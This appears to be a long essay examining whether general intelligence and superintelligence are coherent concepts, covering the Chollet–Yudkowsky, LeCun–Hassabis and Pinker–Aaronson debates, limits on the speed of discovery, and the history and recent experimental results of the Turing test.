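In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, published in November 2017, François Chollet, the engineer who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued against the idea that an AI could redesign itself into something vastly more intelligent. He held that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that "we know this for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem. If intelligence is a way of solving problems, he argued, it makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He considered humans specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses,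 and doubted that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would survive more than a few days.

Chollet also thought that much of what people call their intelligence lies outside their heads. His summary, reproduced in Florent Crivello's blog post *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, begins "Intelligence is situational" and describes the brain as one piece of a system that includes the body, other people and culture. As evidence, he said that children who grow up without human company never acquire language or normal human behaviour.

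Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that an intelligence explosion is possible, answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that no method works in every conceivable universe. If the future bore no relation to the past, people would be helpless. But the actual universe is orderly, and he argued that this makes some methods plainly more general than others.

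He illustrated this with coins that may be biased. The narrowest method gives every coin a 73 per cent chance of landing heads, regardless of earlier tosses. A more general method, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the probability of heads after M heads and N tails at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so it starts at one half and reaches five sixths after four heads in a row. If the coin does land heads 73 per cent of the time, Laplace's rule soon does about as well as the narrow method. If it lands heads 7 per cent of the time, someone using the narrow method keeps calling heads and is right 7 per cent of the time, while someone using Laplace's rule soon calls tails and is right 93 per cent of the time.

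But Laplace's rule only counts heads and tails. If the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, it settles on a one-third chance of heads, whereas a person sees the pattern and predicts each toss almost perfectly. Solomonoff induction, the idealised method at the top of Yudkowsky's list, considers every pattern that a program could generate and favours those with shorter programs, but no real computer can carry it out.

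Each of these methods does worse than the one before it in some situations. Somebody who knows from the start that the coin is biased 73 to 27 will predict the early tosses slightly better than Laplace's rule does. Yudkowsky accepts this but points out that the loss is small. A method can do much better in many orderly situations and only a little worse in a few others, which is enough to call it more general unless someone gives those few enormous weight.

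Yudkowsky says that humans solve a much more general problem than octopuses do, "which is why we can walk on the Moon and the octopus can't". Chollet could answer that the astronauts relied on a huge organisation and several centuries of physics. No single brain could have got them there, so the example supports his view that much of human ability comes from culture. However, if brains and culture together can get people to the Moon, the combination is impressively general even if a brain on its own isn't. An engineer could then try to build something as general as the combination.

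Yudkowsky thought it an open question whether the part of the brain that controls movement could adapt to an octopus's body. He expected that people given a console and an octopus-shaped robot would learn to work it, as they learn to fly aeroplanes. He also thought that the neglected children proved little. The visual part of the brain develops badly without light because evolution could rely on light being there, just as it could rely on children having other people around them. The children's cases therefore don't show how much of a skill is stored in the surroundings. He also mentioned AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, without the human games that earlier versions had studied. This shows that one body of human knowledge wasn't essential. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most of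 the things human knowledge is about.

In 2019 Chollet proposed a measure of intelligence based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he described human intelligence as general only in a limited sense.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun restated the case against generality on a podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he said the concept "makes absolutely no sense", because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. He called people's belief in their own generality "simply an illusion". As an example, he said people are not good at chess because playing well requires exploring a branching tree of moves and replies, and they explore too slowly and remember too little.

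Hassabis answered on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". He mainly argued that general intelligence is different from universal intelligence. He thinks brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines, which can in theory learn anything computable. But he granted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorems, any finite system in practice has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. He found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Magnus Carlsen's play may not be strictly optimal, since he has finite memory and limited time to choose a move, but Hassabis thought it incredible that a brain like that could play so well.

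LeCun replied in a 2026 paper with Goldfeder and colleagues. They deny confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. They use "universal intelligence" to mean the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment (Legg and Hutter's formal measure averages over all of these), while Hassabis's general intelligence is the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They think humans have neither. They write that it is "far from an obvious fact" that the brain is even roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, and that in any case its practical limits leave "only a tiny sliver of possible problems" within reach.

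The sliver is indeed tiny. A function of ten yes-or-no inputs assigns a yes or a no to each of 1,024 combinations, so there are more than 10^308 such functions. Writing out one function of a hundred inputs in full takes a table of about 10^30 entries, and hardly any of these functions has a much shorter description. No physical system could handle more than a sliver of them, so by this standard even a planet-sized computer would be "specialised". Counting this way gives every patternless table the same weight as arithmetic, which is the assumption that made the no-free-lunch theorems irrelevant to the actual world. Better evidence for LeCun's view is that people are poor at some tasks with plenty of pattern in them, such as chess, long mental calculations, and finding their way by echoes. These gaps show that human generality is incomplete, but calling it an illusion is a much stronger claim.

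Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This would be decisive if every task needed its own share, but someone who has learned to read doesn't have to learn again for every book. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on several tasks can help when the tasks have structure in common, and can hurt when they compete for the model's capacity. Experiments are needed to find out how often each happens. Their related point about planning is more careful. Some kinds of planning become intractable in the worst case, so although planning is often possible in practice, there is no reason to expect broad generality to require few resources. Needing many resources would not make the concept of general intelligence incoherent.

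LeCun seems to accept most of what people want from the concept of AGI. He told Manyika he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but said he disagreed with the word "general". He therefore expects AGI if the term means a machine that matches people in every domain.

### What a system can do in principle and what it can afford

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has its own weakness, because a machine that can run any program need not have general intelligence. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Turing showed that a single machine can do the work of any other if somebody gives it the other machine's table as instructions. A home computer from the 1980s could do the same with enough extra memory, and so could a patient clerk with a pencil and endless paper. Yet nobody thinks that a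 home computer has general intelligence. Somebody else has to write its chess program because it can't work out how to play chess itself.

Hassabis was talking about learning, which is harder than following instructions. Even so, the home computer could eventually learn any computable pattern by a crude method: trying every possible program, shortest first, until one reproduces the data. (Since some programs never stop, it has to run them all a little at a time.) But a decent chess program is far longer than 100 binary digits, and there are about 10^30 programs of just that length. A computer that tests a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years to get through them.

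So in principle almost any computer can learn anything computable, but nothing can do it with a practical amount of resources. Neither fact distinguishes a person from a home computer, so it is more useful to ask how many kinds of problem a system can learn to solve with the time, memory and data it has. This is a matter of degree, so people can score very high, as Hassabis says, even if much higher scores are possible, as LeCun says.

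The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Hassabis. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. Brains can run any computation if they have enough time and external memory, and people can extend both with notebooks and computers. People also invent new explanations, by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and Deutsch sees no limit to what this process can explain. For example, people have worked out what stars are made of, although nothing in their evolution prepared them for it. Deutsch concludes that an alien or machine could think faster and remember more than people, but couldn't understand anything that is forever beyond them.

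The doubtful step in Deutsch's argument is from running a computation to understanding it. A clerk could carry out every operation in a long computer-generated proof without knowing what it proved. Deutsch would reply that the clerk could then look for an explanation, but he can't promise that anyone would find it, even in billions of years. People have crossed many boundaries, which is decent evidence that they will cross more but much weaker evidence that they can cross them all. Deutsch's claim is also about what people could do eventually, whereas employers, teachers and engineers want to know what a system can do soon. Even so, he doesn't claim that people could solve every problem. He thinks they can achieve anything the laws of nature allow, given the right knowledge, and those laws don't allow a checker that is right about every program.

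### Mysticism as an attitude

"Mystical" can also describe how people talk about AGI. In 2011 the economist Robin Hanson parodied such talk in a blog post called *The Betterness Explosion*. He imagined somebody discovering the general theory of betterness, using it to make things better, including their own ability to do so, and soon leaving the rest of the world far behind. Nobody worries about this, because "better" is just a convenient word for many separate kinds of improvement. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" likewise covers many separate mental abilities, and that it has no general theory to discover.

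The parody makes fun of an attitude, but it also suggests that "intelligence", like "weed", doesn't pick out one real kind of thing. The comparison with betterness may be unfair, though. A better toaster and a better marriage have nothing useful in common, whereas Laplace's rule works for coins, rainfall and faulty light bulbs. It takes research to find out how much different mental abilities have in common.

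Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, are more concerned with who benefits from talk of AGI. They report that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at the office, and they describe a belief in "a big, possibly benevolent robot god" that will rescue humanity. They argue that executives and investors use the promise of AGI to attract money and avoid accountability, and that the definitions mostly suit the people who offer them. All of this could be true even if the concept were clear. People have worshipped the sun and used gold mines to commit fraud, but the concepts of sun and gold are still coherent. Hanna and Bender also complain that AGI "famously lacks a precise meaning", but the chanting is not evidence for or against that.

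Some of their examples matter more because the attitude affects the reasoning. They report that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. A broadly competent system might design better batteries, but somebody would still have to build power stations and persuade voters to pay for them. Schmidt's conclusion therefore depends on AGI having something much closer to the power to solve any problem, which is the idea Pinker was complaining about.

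## The argument from a sped-up Einstein

Aaronson's example of a superintelligence is a machine that thinks as Albert Einstein did, but a thousand times faster. Readers can accept this example without believing that a machine could solve every problem. He used it to argue, in five steps, that the concept of superintelligence makes sense even though he couldn't define it.

1. A computer can simulate the thinking that goes on in a brain.
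2. A good enough simulation of Einstein's brain would say whatever Einstein would have said in the same situation.
3. The simulation could run a thousand times faster than the original, and people could copy it.
4. Almost anyone would call the result superintelligent.
5. So the word "superintelligence" plainly applies to something that could exist, whether or not anyone can define it.

People reason like this about other vague words. Nobody can say exactly how high a hill has to be before it becomes a mountain, but Everest is a mountain by any standard, so "mountain" isn't an empty word.

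Aaronson imagined giving the machine the physics that Einstein knew in 1904. He thought it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. The real Einstein took about ten years to get from one theory to the other, which a thousandfold speedup would cut to less than four days. In a year, the machine would have whatever thoughts Einstein would have had in a millennium at his peak. Aaronson then added simulations of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, of Jane Austen, and of Pinker himself, all equally fast and able to talk to thousands of copies of themselves.

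He didn't expect anyone to build AI by copying brains. Nobody could copy Einstein's brain, because the pathologist preserved it in warm rather than cold formaldehyde, and the details of its wiring are lost. But the argument only requires that such a machine be possible.

### Can a computer simulate a brain?

The physicist Roger Penrose would reject the first step. By Aaronson's summary, Penrose believes that structures inside neurons called microtubules use undiscovered physics that no computer can imitate. Aaronson thinks people must either accept something like this or concede that a superintelligence could in principle run on a digital computer.

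He also says that if a simulated Einstein is possible, "it can be sped up a thousandfold", but this doesn't follow. A weather model that takes two days to work out tomorrow's weather is useless as a forecast, even if it is perfectly accurate. How fast a simulated brain could run depends on how much detail it needs, which nobody yet knows. If it only has to track which neurons fire, the prospects are good, since a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second and a computer chip performs billions of operations in that time. If it has to track every molecule, no foreseeable computer could run it as fast as a real brain, let alone faster.

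A reader of Aaronson's blog also suggested that Einstein may have owed his ideas partly to things he happened to see or do on particular days. If so, a simulation might need a whole world around it, not just the comfortable simulated study and conversations with living physicists that Aaronson had provided. However, the argument requires only something with Einstein's ability, placed in surroundings where he could have worked, even if it doesn't repeat his life.

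### "In many areas Einstein was no Einstein"

Pinker denied that speeding Einstein up would make him a superintelligence. Einstein was not at his best in quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he believed that only a world government could prevent humanity from destroying itself. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted it to threaten the Soviet Union with them unless the Soviets submitted to world government. A machine that gave such advice in seconds rather than years would not obviously be superintelligent. Pinker concluded that brilliance is a system that does particular things in particular ways, not an "uncanny across-the-board power".

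Mateus Araújo, commenting on Aaronson's post, thought this unfairly changed the standard. He wrote that nobody requires a superintelligence to be perfect in every field, and that discovering relativity in a couple of hours would be enough for him. But the sped-up Einstein would not meet Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in virtually all domains. He dominates the real Einstein, because he does everything at least as well and faster, but he doesn't dominate Jane Austen, who wrote better novels.

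Aaronson's larger group fills many of these gaps, but it does so by combining people with different skills, much as a hospital can treat almost any illness because its doctors have different specialties. This fits Pinker's view of intelligence as a collection of mechanisms. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who had taken part in the email debate, made this point in the comments under Aaronson's post. He saw "very little reason" to think that the qualities of mind that made Austen exceptional had anything in common with those that made Ramanujan exceptional.

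Davis also imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. Working a thousand times faster, the scientist would probably write thousands of mediocre papers and make no breakthrough. Speed therefore did not make Einstein a genius, and Davis doubted that anyone could say how much more a faster Einstein would have discovered after general relativity.

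Aaronson answered by describing a sped-up community of great thinkers that produces a prize-worthy novel at one click and a first-rate computer science paper at the next. He asked Davis whether this was impossible, possible but never going to happen, or likely to happen but not a case of superintelligence. If Davis meant the last, they disagreed only about a word. Davis replied that great novels come from a lifetime of experience. If someone had clicked for another Austen novel after *Pride and Prejudice*, the result might not have been *Emma*, let alone *War and Peace*. Aaronson then imagined literary scholars raised in a library that lacked only Austen's work. They read her novels and a thousand new simulated ones without knowing which were which, and judged the simulated ones to be as good as hers.

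Here Aaronson assumed that the extra work would be good, which Davis doubted. A simulated Austen would write what Austen would have written in a thousand years, and nobody knows what that is. Einstein's record isn't encouraging, since he spent his last decades on a theory that led nowhere. Aaronson accepted that a thousand more years might have added little, though he called this a "radical, non-obvious position". But the argument doesn't need the extra thousand years. Davis accepted that a sped-up Einstein might have produced the great papers of 1905 within a day and general relativity within a week, and no human has ever worked that fast.

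Davis also replied that if someone filmed all of human history and played the film a thousand times faster, everything would happen a thousand times sooner, and asked, "So what?" This would be a good answer if everyone sped up together, because nobody would notice a difference. In Aaronson's example, only the machines speed up, so they get a thousand years of thought for each year that everyone else gets.

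### Searching for a theory

Pinker then argued that speed does little for scientific discovery. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so speeding up the search by a constant factor would be "a rounding error".

Suppose that specifying a theory takes n yes-or-no choices, which gives 2ⁿ candidates. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a blind searcher who works a thousand times faster can handle about ten more choices in the same time. A searcher who could cover theories of 60 choices could then cover theories of 70, which is a small gain if the true theory takes 200.

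Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". His machine simulated Einstein, so it was already as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the space of theories before he sped it up. He chose this example over a machine with better shortcuts than Einstein's because he didn't want to assume anything that might be impossible.

Speeding up a search is of little use unless the searcher is skilled. Suppose a theory requires 60 yes-or-no choices and a searcher checks one candidate a second. Blind search would take about 37 billion years, and a thousandfold speed-up would still leave 37 million. A skilled searcher who can settle half the choices by insight has only 2³⁰ candidates to check, which would take 34 years, or 12 days with the same speed-up.

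Pinker's point still applies to what the machine could do next. With the same skill, a theory of 100 choices would take 36 million years at normal speed and about 36,000 years at a thousand times that speed. The sped-up Einstein would reach relativity much sooner than the real one did, but might not get much further.

### Waiting for data

Scientists also have to find out what the world is like, and Pinker pointed out that particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials would not run any faster because somebody was thinking faster. If a fraction w of the time needed for a discovery goes on waiting for data, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

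$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If half the time is spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thought can only double the rate of discovery. If waiting takes a tenth of the time, the limit is tenfold. How much this matters therefore depends on the field. Mathematicians and novelists hardly wait for experiments, while people who test drugs wait for years.

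Relativity is a case where the thinking took most of the time. Araújo argued that the physics behind special relativity was in place by 1862, so a fast enough mind could have found it 43 years early. General relativity also needed new geometry, but mathematicians had developed that without experiments, so he thought it could have come 53 years early. Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* (2026) also treats general relativity as a discovery made when data were scarce. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he notes that experiments had confirmed Newton's physics very precisely. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to a hidden planet.

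A sped-up Einstein would still have had to wait for a test of his theory. His equations gave the shift in Mercury's orbit with nothing adjusted to fit, but as Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) explains, physicists already knew about the shift and wanted a real prediction. The theory implied that the Sun bends passing starlight by twice the Newtonian estimate, and astronomers checked this during the eclipse of 1919. To a mind running a thousand times faster, the three and a half years between the finished theory and the eclipse would have seemed like three and a half thousand. Aaronson had admitted that his Einstein would wait "an excruciatingly long subjective time" for experimental results.

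A virtual world follows whatever laws its programmers gave it, so it can show what a theory implies but not whether the theory is true. One reader's suggestion that fast machines test their theories in virtual worlds therefore wouldn't let them avoid the wait. Science 2.0 points out that physicists already have several candidate theories of quantum gravity, which would reconcile general relativity with quantum physics, and no experiment to decide between them, so a sped-up Einstein might well add another untested theory.

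Kelly's list of claims about AI, quoted in The New Atlantis, includes a short version of Pinker's point: "Intelligences are only one factor in progress." This seems right, and is a good reason to doubt predictions that fast AI would transform every science within months. But it concerns what a superintelligence could achieve in the world, rather than how intelligent it would be. A brilliant doctor alone on a desert island still knows medicine, even though she has no patients to cure.

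### Hassabis's version

Pinker also complained that current AI wasn't heading towards an artificial Einstein, since nobody was mapping Einstein's brain and the language models of 2022 learned statistical patterns instead of picturing physical situations. Hassabis has since proposed testing how close a real system comes to Einstein by training it on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, as El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he says in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

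In *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, Berecki reports that the Machina Mirabilis project limited an AI to what people knew in the early twentieth century, and that the AI failed to find relativity or quantum physics. This doesn't count against Aaronson, who assumed a machine that thinks like Einstein without claiming that anybody had one. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) also proposes testing AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws. If AI systems passed such tests but still produced nothing comparable about the real world, the remaining theories of physics might be too complicated to find or impossible to test. That result would be evidence for Pinker's objection about data.

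Passing Hassabis's test would be astonishing, but it would only show ability in physics. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring a system's overall capacities from a test of one capacity, and a system could presumably discover general relativity and still be very bad at planning a holiday.

### Would we know one if we saw it?

Pinker thought Aaronson's recognition test was too subjective for science. He compared it to the approach of the American judge Potter Stewart, who declined to define hard-core pornography but said he knew it when he saw it.

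Judges can agree and still be wrong, as whole villages were in the seventeenth century when they were sure they could recognise a witch. But some feats depend less on opinion than others. Physicists could check a derivation of general relativity line by line, whoever produced it. Judging novels is more a matter of taste, though Aaronson's jury at least wouldn't know which ones a machine had written. In the Einstein example, the subjective part is the fourth step, that people would call the machine superintelligent. Someone who rejected the word would still have to admit that the machine had found the theory in four days.

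In answer to Pinker's claim that he could recognise a square circle, Aaronson imagined a boss who demands one by tomorrow morning. The employee might offer four arcs that meet at corners, or a diamond, which is a circle if we measure distance along a grid of streets, adding the east-west blocks to the north-south ones. He can't tell which of these the boss would accept, if any. If the boss instead demanded a machine that finds general relativity in four days, the employee would have no idea how to build it, but he would know what the boss wanted.

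### Superman and the home computer

Pinker's comparison with Superman is harder to answer, because nothing about how bodies work connects X-ray vision with flight. He also pointed out that steroids increase strength and speed, but nobody can gain superpowers by taking more and more of them.

Aaronson answered by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a machine for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult sums. The sceptic asks why anyone would bundle such different abilities together, "as if the same 'superpower' would somehow enable all of them". The question would have been reasonable. The answer is that music, letters and sums can all be written as numbers, so a single machine that stores numbers and follows instructions can process all of them.

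This shows that one mechanism can underlie a list of very different abilities, but not that one underlies intelligence. The example also supports Pinker a little, because a computer needs a separate program for each job, and its music player can't keep a calendar. The machine is general in what it can run, but its owner may experience it as a collection of separate gadgets.

Pinker added that people forget how hard each ability is to build. Driving looks simple, yet in 2022 he thought machines were years if not decades from surpassing humans at it, despite huge investment. He also recalled the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s, which are possible but would be very difficult to make and of doubtful benefit. Aaronson agreed that the sceptic's warnings would have been good practical advice for anyone designing a computer, but he didn't think they showed that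 the machine was incoherent.

The two men's examples come out differently under the four senses of "coherent".

| Example | Free of contradiction | Recognisable if met | Physically possible | One real kind of thing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square circle (ordinary geometry) | No | No | No | No |
| Perpetual motion machine | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Superman | Yes | Yes | No, though machines have some of his powers separately | No |
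| General-purpose computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sped-up Einstein and company | Yes | Yes, for most judges | Yes, if the first three steps hold | Not settled |

Pinker's comparison with perpetual motion is his weakest, because perpetual motion would violate the conservation of energy, while no known law rules out a fast artificial mind. Brains already exist, and Aaronson gives reasons to think they are far from the physical limit: a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the brain has to run on little energy, and evolution never selected anyone for understanding algebraic number theory.

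### Faster is not the same as more intelligent

If its premises hold, the argument shows that some system deserving the name "superintelligence" could exist. An argument for AGI needs much less. Suppose someone simulates Davis's mediocre scientist at normal speed. He can hold a conversation, plan a dinner, learn a card game and teach undergraduates, so he is an artificial system competent across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The objections about exponential search and slow experiments don't apply to him, because nobody claims he will discover anything. A critic of this version has to deny that a computer can simulate an ordinary person or insist that "general" means more than the human range.

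Neither version shows that intelligence is a single quantity. Aaronson multiplies only speed by a thousand, and everyone agrees that speed is a quantity. In July he described a more ambitious machine, one that stands to von Neumann "in understanding and insight as von Neumann was to an average person". The comparison makes sense only if insight is a quantity too, or at least if we could tell when one gap in insight is as large as another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that general intelligence is a matter of achieving many kinds of goals in many environments, and that any way of reducing it to one number is arbitrary. They can accept every step of the Einstein argument without giving up that view. We therefore learn little from a sped-up Einstein about a machine with much more insight than Einstein had. To predict what such a machine could do, we would need to know whether the abilities that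 make up insight increase together.

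## The Turing test as a substitute for a definition

In the essay that Aaronson posted, Pinker complained that for decades Turing's test had mainly served to remind people that observers are easy to fool. As Pinker said, Turing had replaced one question with another, and Turing was open about it. But the question he replaced was whether machines can think, which is different from whether general intelligence is a coherent concept.

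In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered starting with definitions of "machine" and "think". He argued that if the definitions followed ordinary usage, people would have to settle whether machines can think with something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He thought the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a related one that he could state more clearly and that people could test. Pinker has also called general intelligence meaningless.

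### How the imitation game works

The game starts with three human players. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, for example by describing a woman's hairstyle as his own. The woman tries to help, but if she says she is the woman, the man can say the same.

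Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. The machine therefore has to do as well as a man who is pretending to be a woman. Turing didn't say clearly whether the machine should also pretend to be a woman, and most researchers have asked judges to tell a machine from a human.

Turing let the judge ask about anything instead of defining generality. His sample questions include a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and he thought questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". A program that could only play chess would fail when the judge asked for a poem. Turing left out physical abilities because he saw no reason to penalise a machine for losing a beauty contest.

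In Turing's example, the contestant takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is a hundred too low. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the contestants correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a forecast separate from the test's pass mark, although people often treat it as the pass mark. In 1952 Turing said on BBC radio that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass, which suggests he did not think fooling 30 per cent of judges was enough.

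### Definition, sufficient condition or evidence

Turing did not mean the game as an operational definition of thinking. Such a definition would imply that a machine that failed the game could not think. Turing granted that a machine might think in a way so unlike a person's that it would lose, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. He called this objection "a very strong one" but said that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. In the 1952 broadcast he also said that he was not trying to define thinking.

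His reply suggests that he saw success in the game as a sufficient condition for thinking. Swimming across the English Channel is enough to show that someone can swim, though many swimmers couldn't do it. Similarly, any machine that does well would count as thinking, but some thinking machines would do badly.

The philosopher James Moor made a weaker claim for the game in *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976). He argued that success would be good inductive evidence that a machine thinks, just as conversation is much of our evidence that other people do. Further evidence could overturn that conclusion, much as we would change our minds about the Channel swimmer if we learned that most of the crossing was by boat. On Moor's view, the test is only as good as our reasons for believing that a machine couldn't pass it without thinking, and those reasons may weaken as we learn more about machines.

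Turing compared the game to a viva voce, or oral exam, which fits this view. The examiner wants to know whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion", and keeps asking questions until a memorised answer would no longer help. Examiners learn a lot about a student's understanding this way, although nobody defines understanding as passing an oral exam.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot bases another reading on Turing's 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*. Turing remarked there that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person might see intelligence in a machine while another, who had worked out its rules, saw none. Proudfoot concludes that Turing thought of intelligence as many people think of colour. A machine is intelligent if it seems so to an average judge in the right conditions,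 just as a tomato is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal light. The game supplies the right conditions because the judge knows that one contestant is a machine and can compare it with a real person. Proudfoot thinks this guards against our habit of seeing minds where there are none.

If she is right, Turing had a better reason for involving an observer than Pinker allowed. But judges in the game have to say which contestant is human, and a contestant can seem very intelligent without seeming at all human. If a judge identifies the machine because it knows too much, the machine loses even though its intelligence impressed the judge.

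### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

Pinker's charge fits the early chatbots best. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that looked for keywords in what people typed and turned their statements into questions. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, so if someone mentioned their mother, it might ask them to say more about their family. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

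She knew that she was typing to a program, though, so ELIZA had moved her without deceiving her. Weizenbaum objected when people treated it as a candidate for the Turing test. A judge who expects a machine and can compare it with a person is much harder to fool. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, ran from 1991 to 2019. The best entry won a bronze medal every year, but no program won the silver medal, which required fooling half the judges in a three-player game. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers tried games lasting 5 to 25 minutes without producing a silver medallist. If judges had been as easy to fool as Pinker suggests, a program would probably have won the silver medal and its $25,000 prize.

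In 2014 the organisers of a contest held on the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test after it fooled a third of the judges. They had treated Turing's forecast as the pass mark. The programmers had given the chatbot the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could blame gaps in his knowledge on his age and his clumsy English on his being foreign. Pinker's complaint seems fair here, because the character made the program harder to detect without making it more capable.

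### Jones and Bergen's experiments

The evidence changed when *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that judges picked a language model as the human more often than they picked actual people. The peer-reviewed version is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026).

They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at their university in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human contestant. The judge saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages. If the judges guessed at random, the machine would win half the time.

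Jones and Bergen told the language models that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human, and gave them some background about the game and recent news. They also told some of the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. As a check on the judges, they included a version of ELIZA.

| Machine | Instructions | Won against undergraduates | Won against Prolific judges | Won overall |
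| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | Character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Its 1960s script | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges usually caught ELIZA, so they weren't all guessing. When Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of the time, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

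GPT-4.5's 73 per cent is odd if the test measures whether judges can tell a machine from a person. Someone who reversed the judges' verdicts would have been right 73 per cent of the time, so the judges had noticed some difference between the conversations and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen think judges compare each contestant with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than many people do.

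This also explains some of ELIZA's wins. Several judges took it for the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, and they expected an AI to be polite like the chatbots they knew. Nobody could have had that expectation in 1966, before those chatbots existed.

Turing's method lets judges ask about anything, from chess to poetry to tax law, but these judges made little use of that freedom. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The wins are therefore weak evidence that the models were competent across a wide range of tasks.

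Bergen draws a similar conclusion in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. He says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the models won by making the sort of mistakes people make. He doubts this is the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind. However, Turing foresaw the trick when he described a machine that gets its sums wrong on purpose.

### Other recent tests

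Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely. They set no time limit, and they also ran the man-and-woman game so they could apply his standard for passing. GPT-4-Turbo failed badly by that standard. Judges identified the machine in 36 of 37 games, but were right in only 16 of the 37 games between a man and a woman.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers found that models pass. Their judges took about 14 minutes on average to spot the machine. But they found no significant link between the length of a game and whether the judge was right, and Jones and Bergen's models still did well in 15-minute games. The choice of model and instructions seems a more likely explanation. Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than the GPT-4.5 that Jones and Bergen tested, and told it to write formally,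 while Jones and Bergen's most successful models used slang.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also let judges take as long as they liked. The researchers expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finland, because such models learn from much less Finnish text than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a great deal from the written language. They asked the model to write its own instructions for the game. Out of 36 judges, 17 picked the person, 16 picked the machine and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the judges may still have had some real ability, since judges who are right 60 per cent of the time would often produce a result like this by chance. Judges did worst when they relied on style, because many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human.

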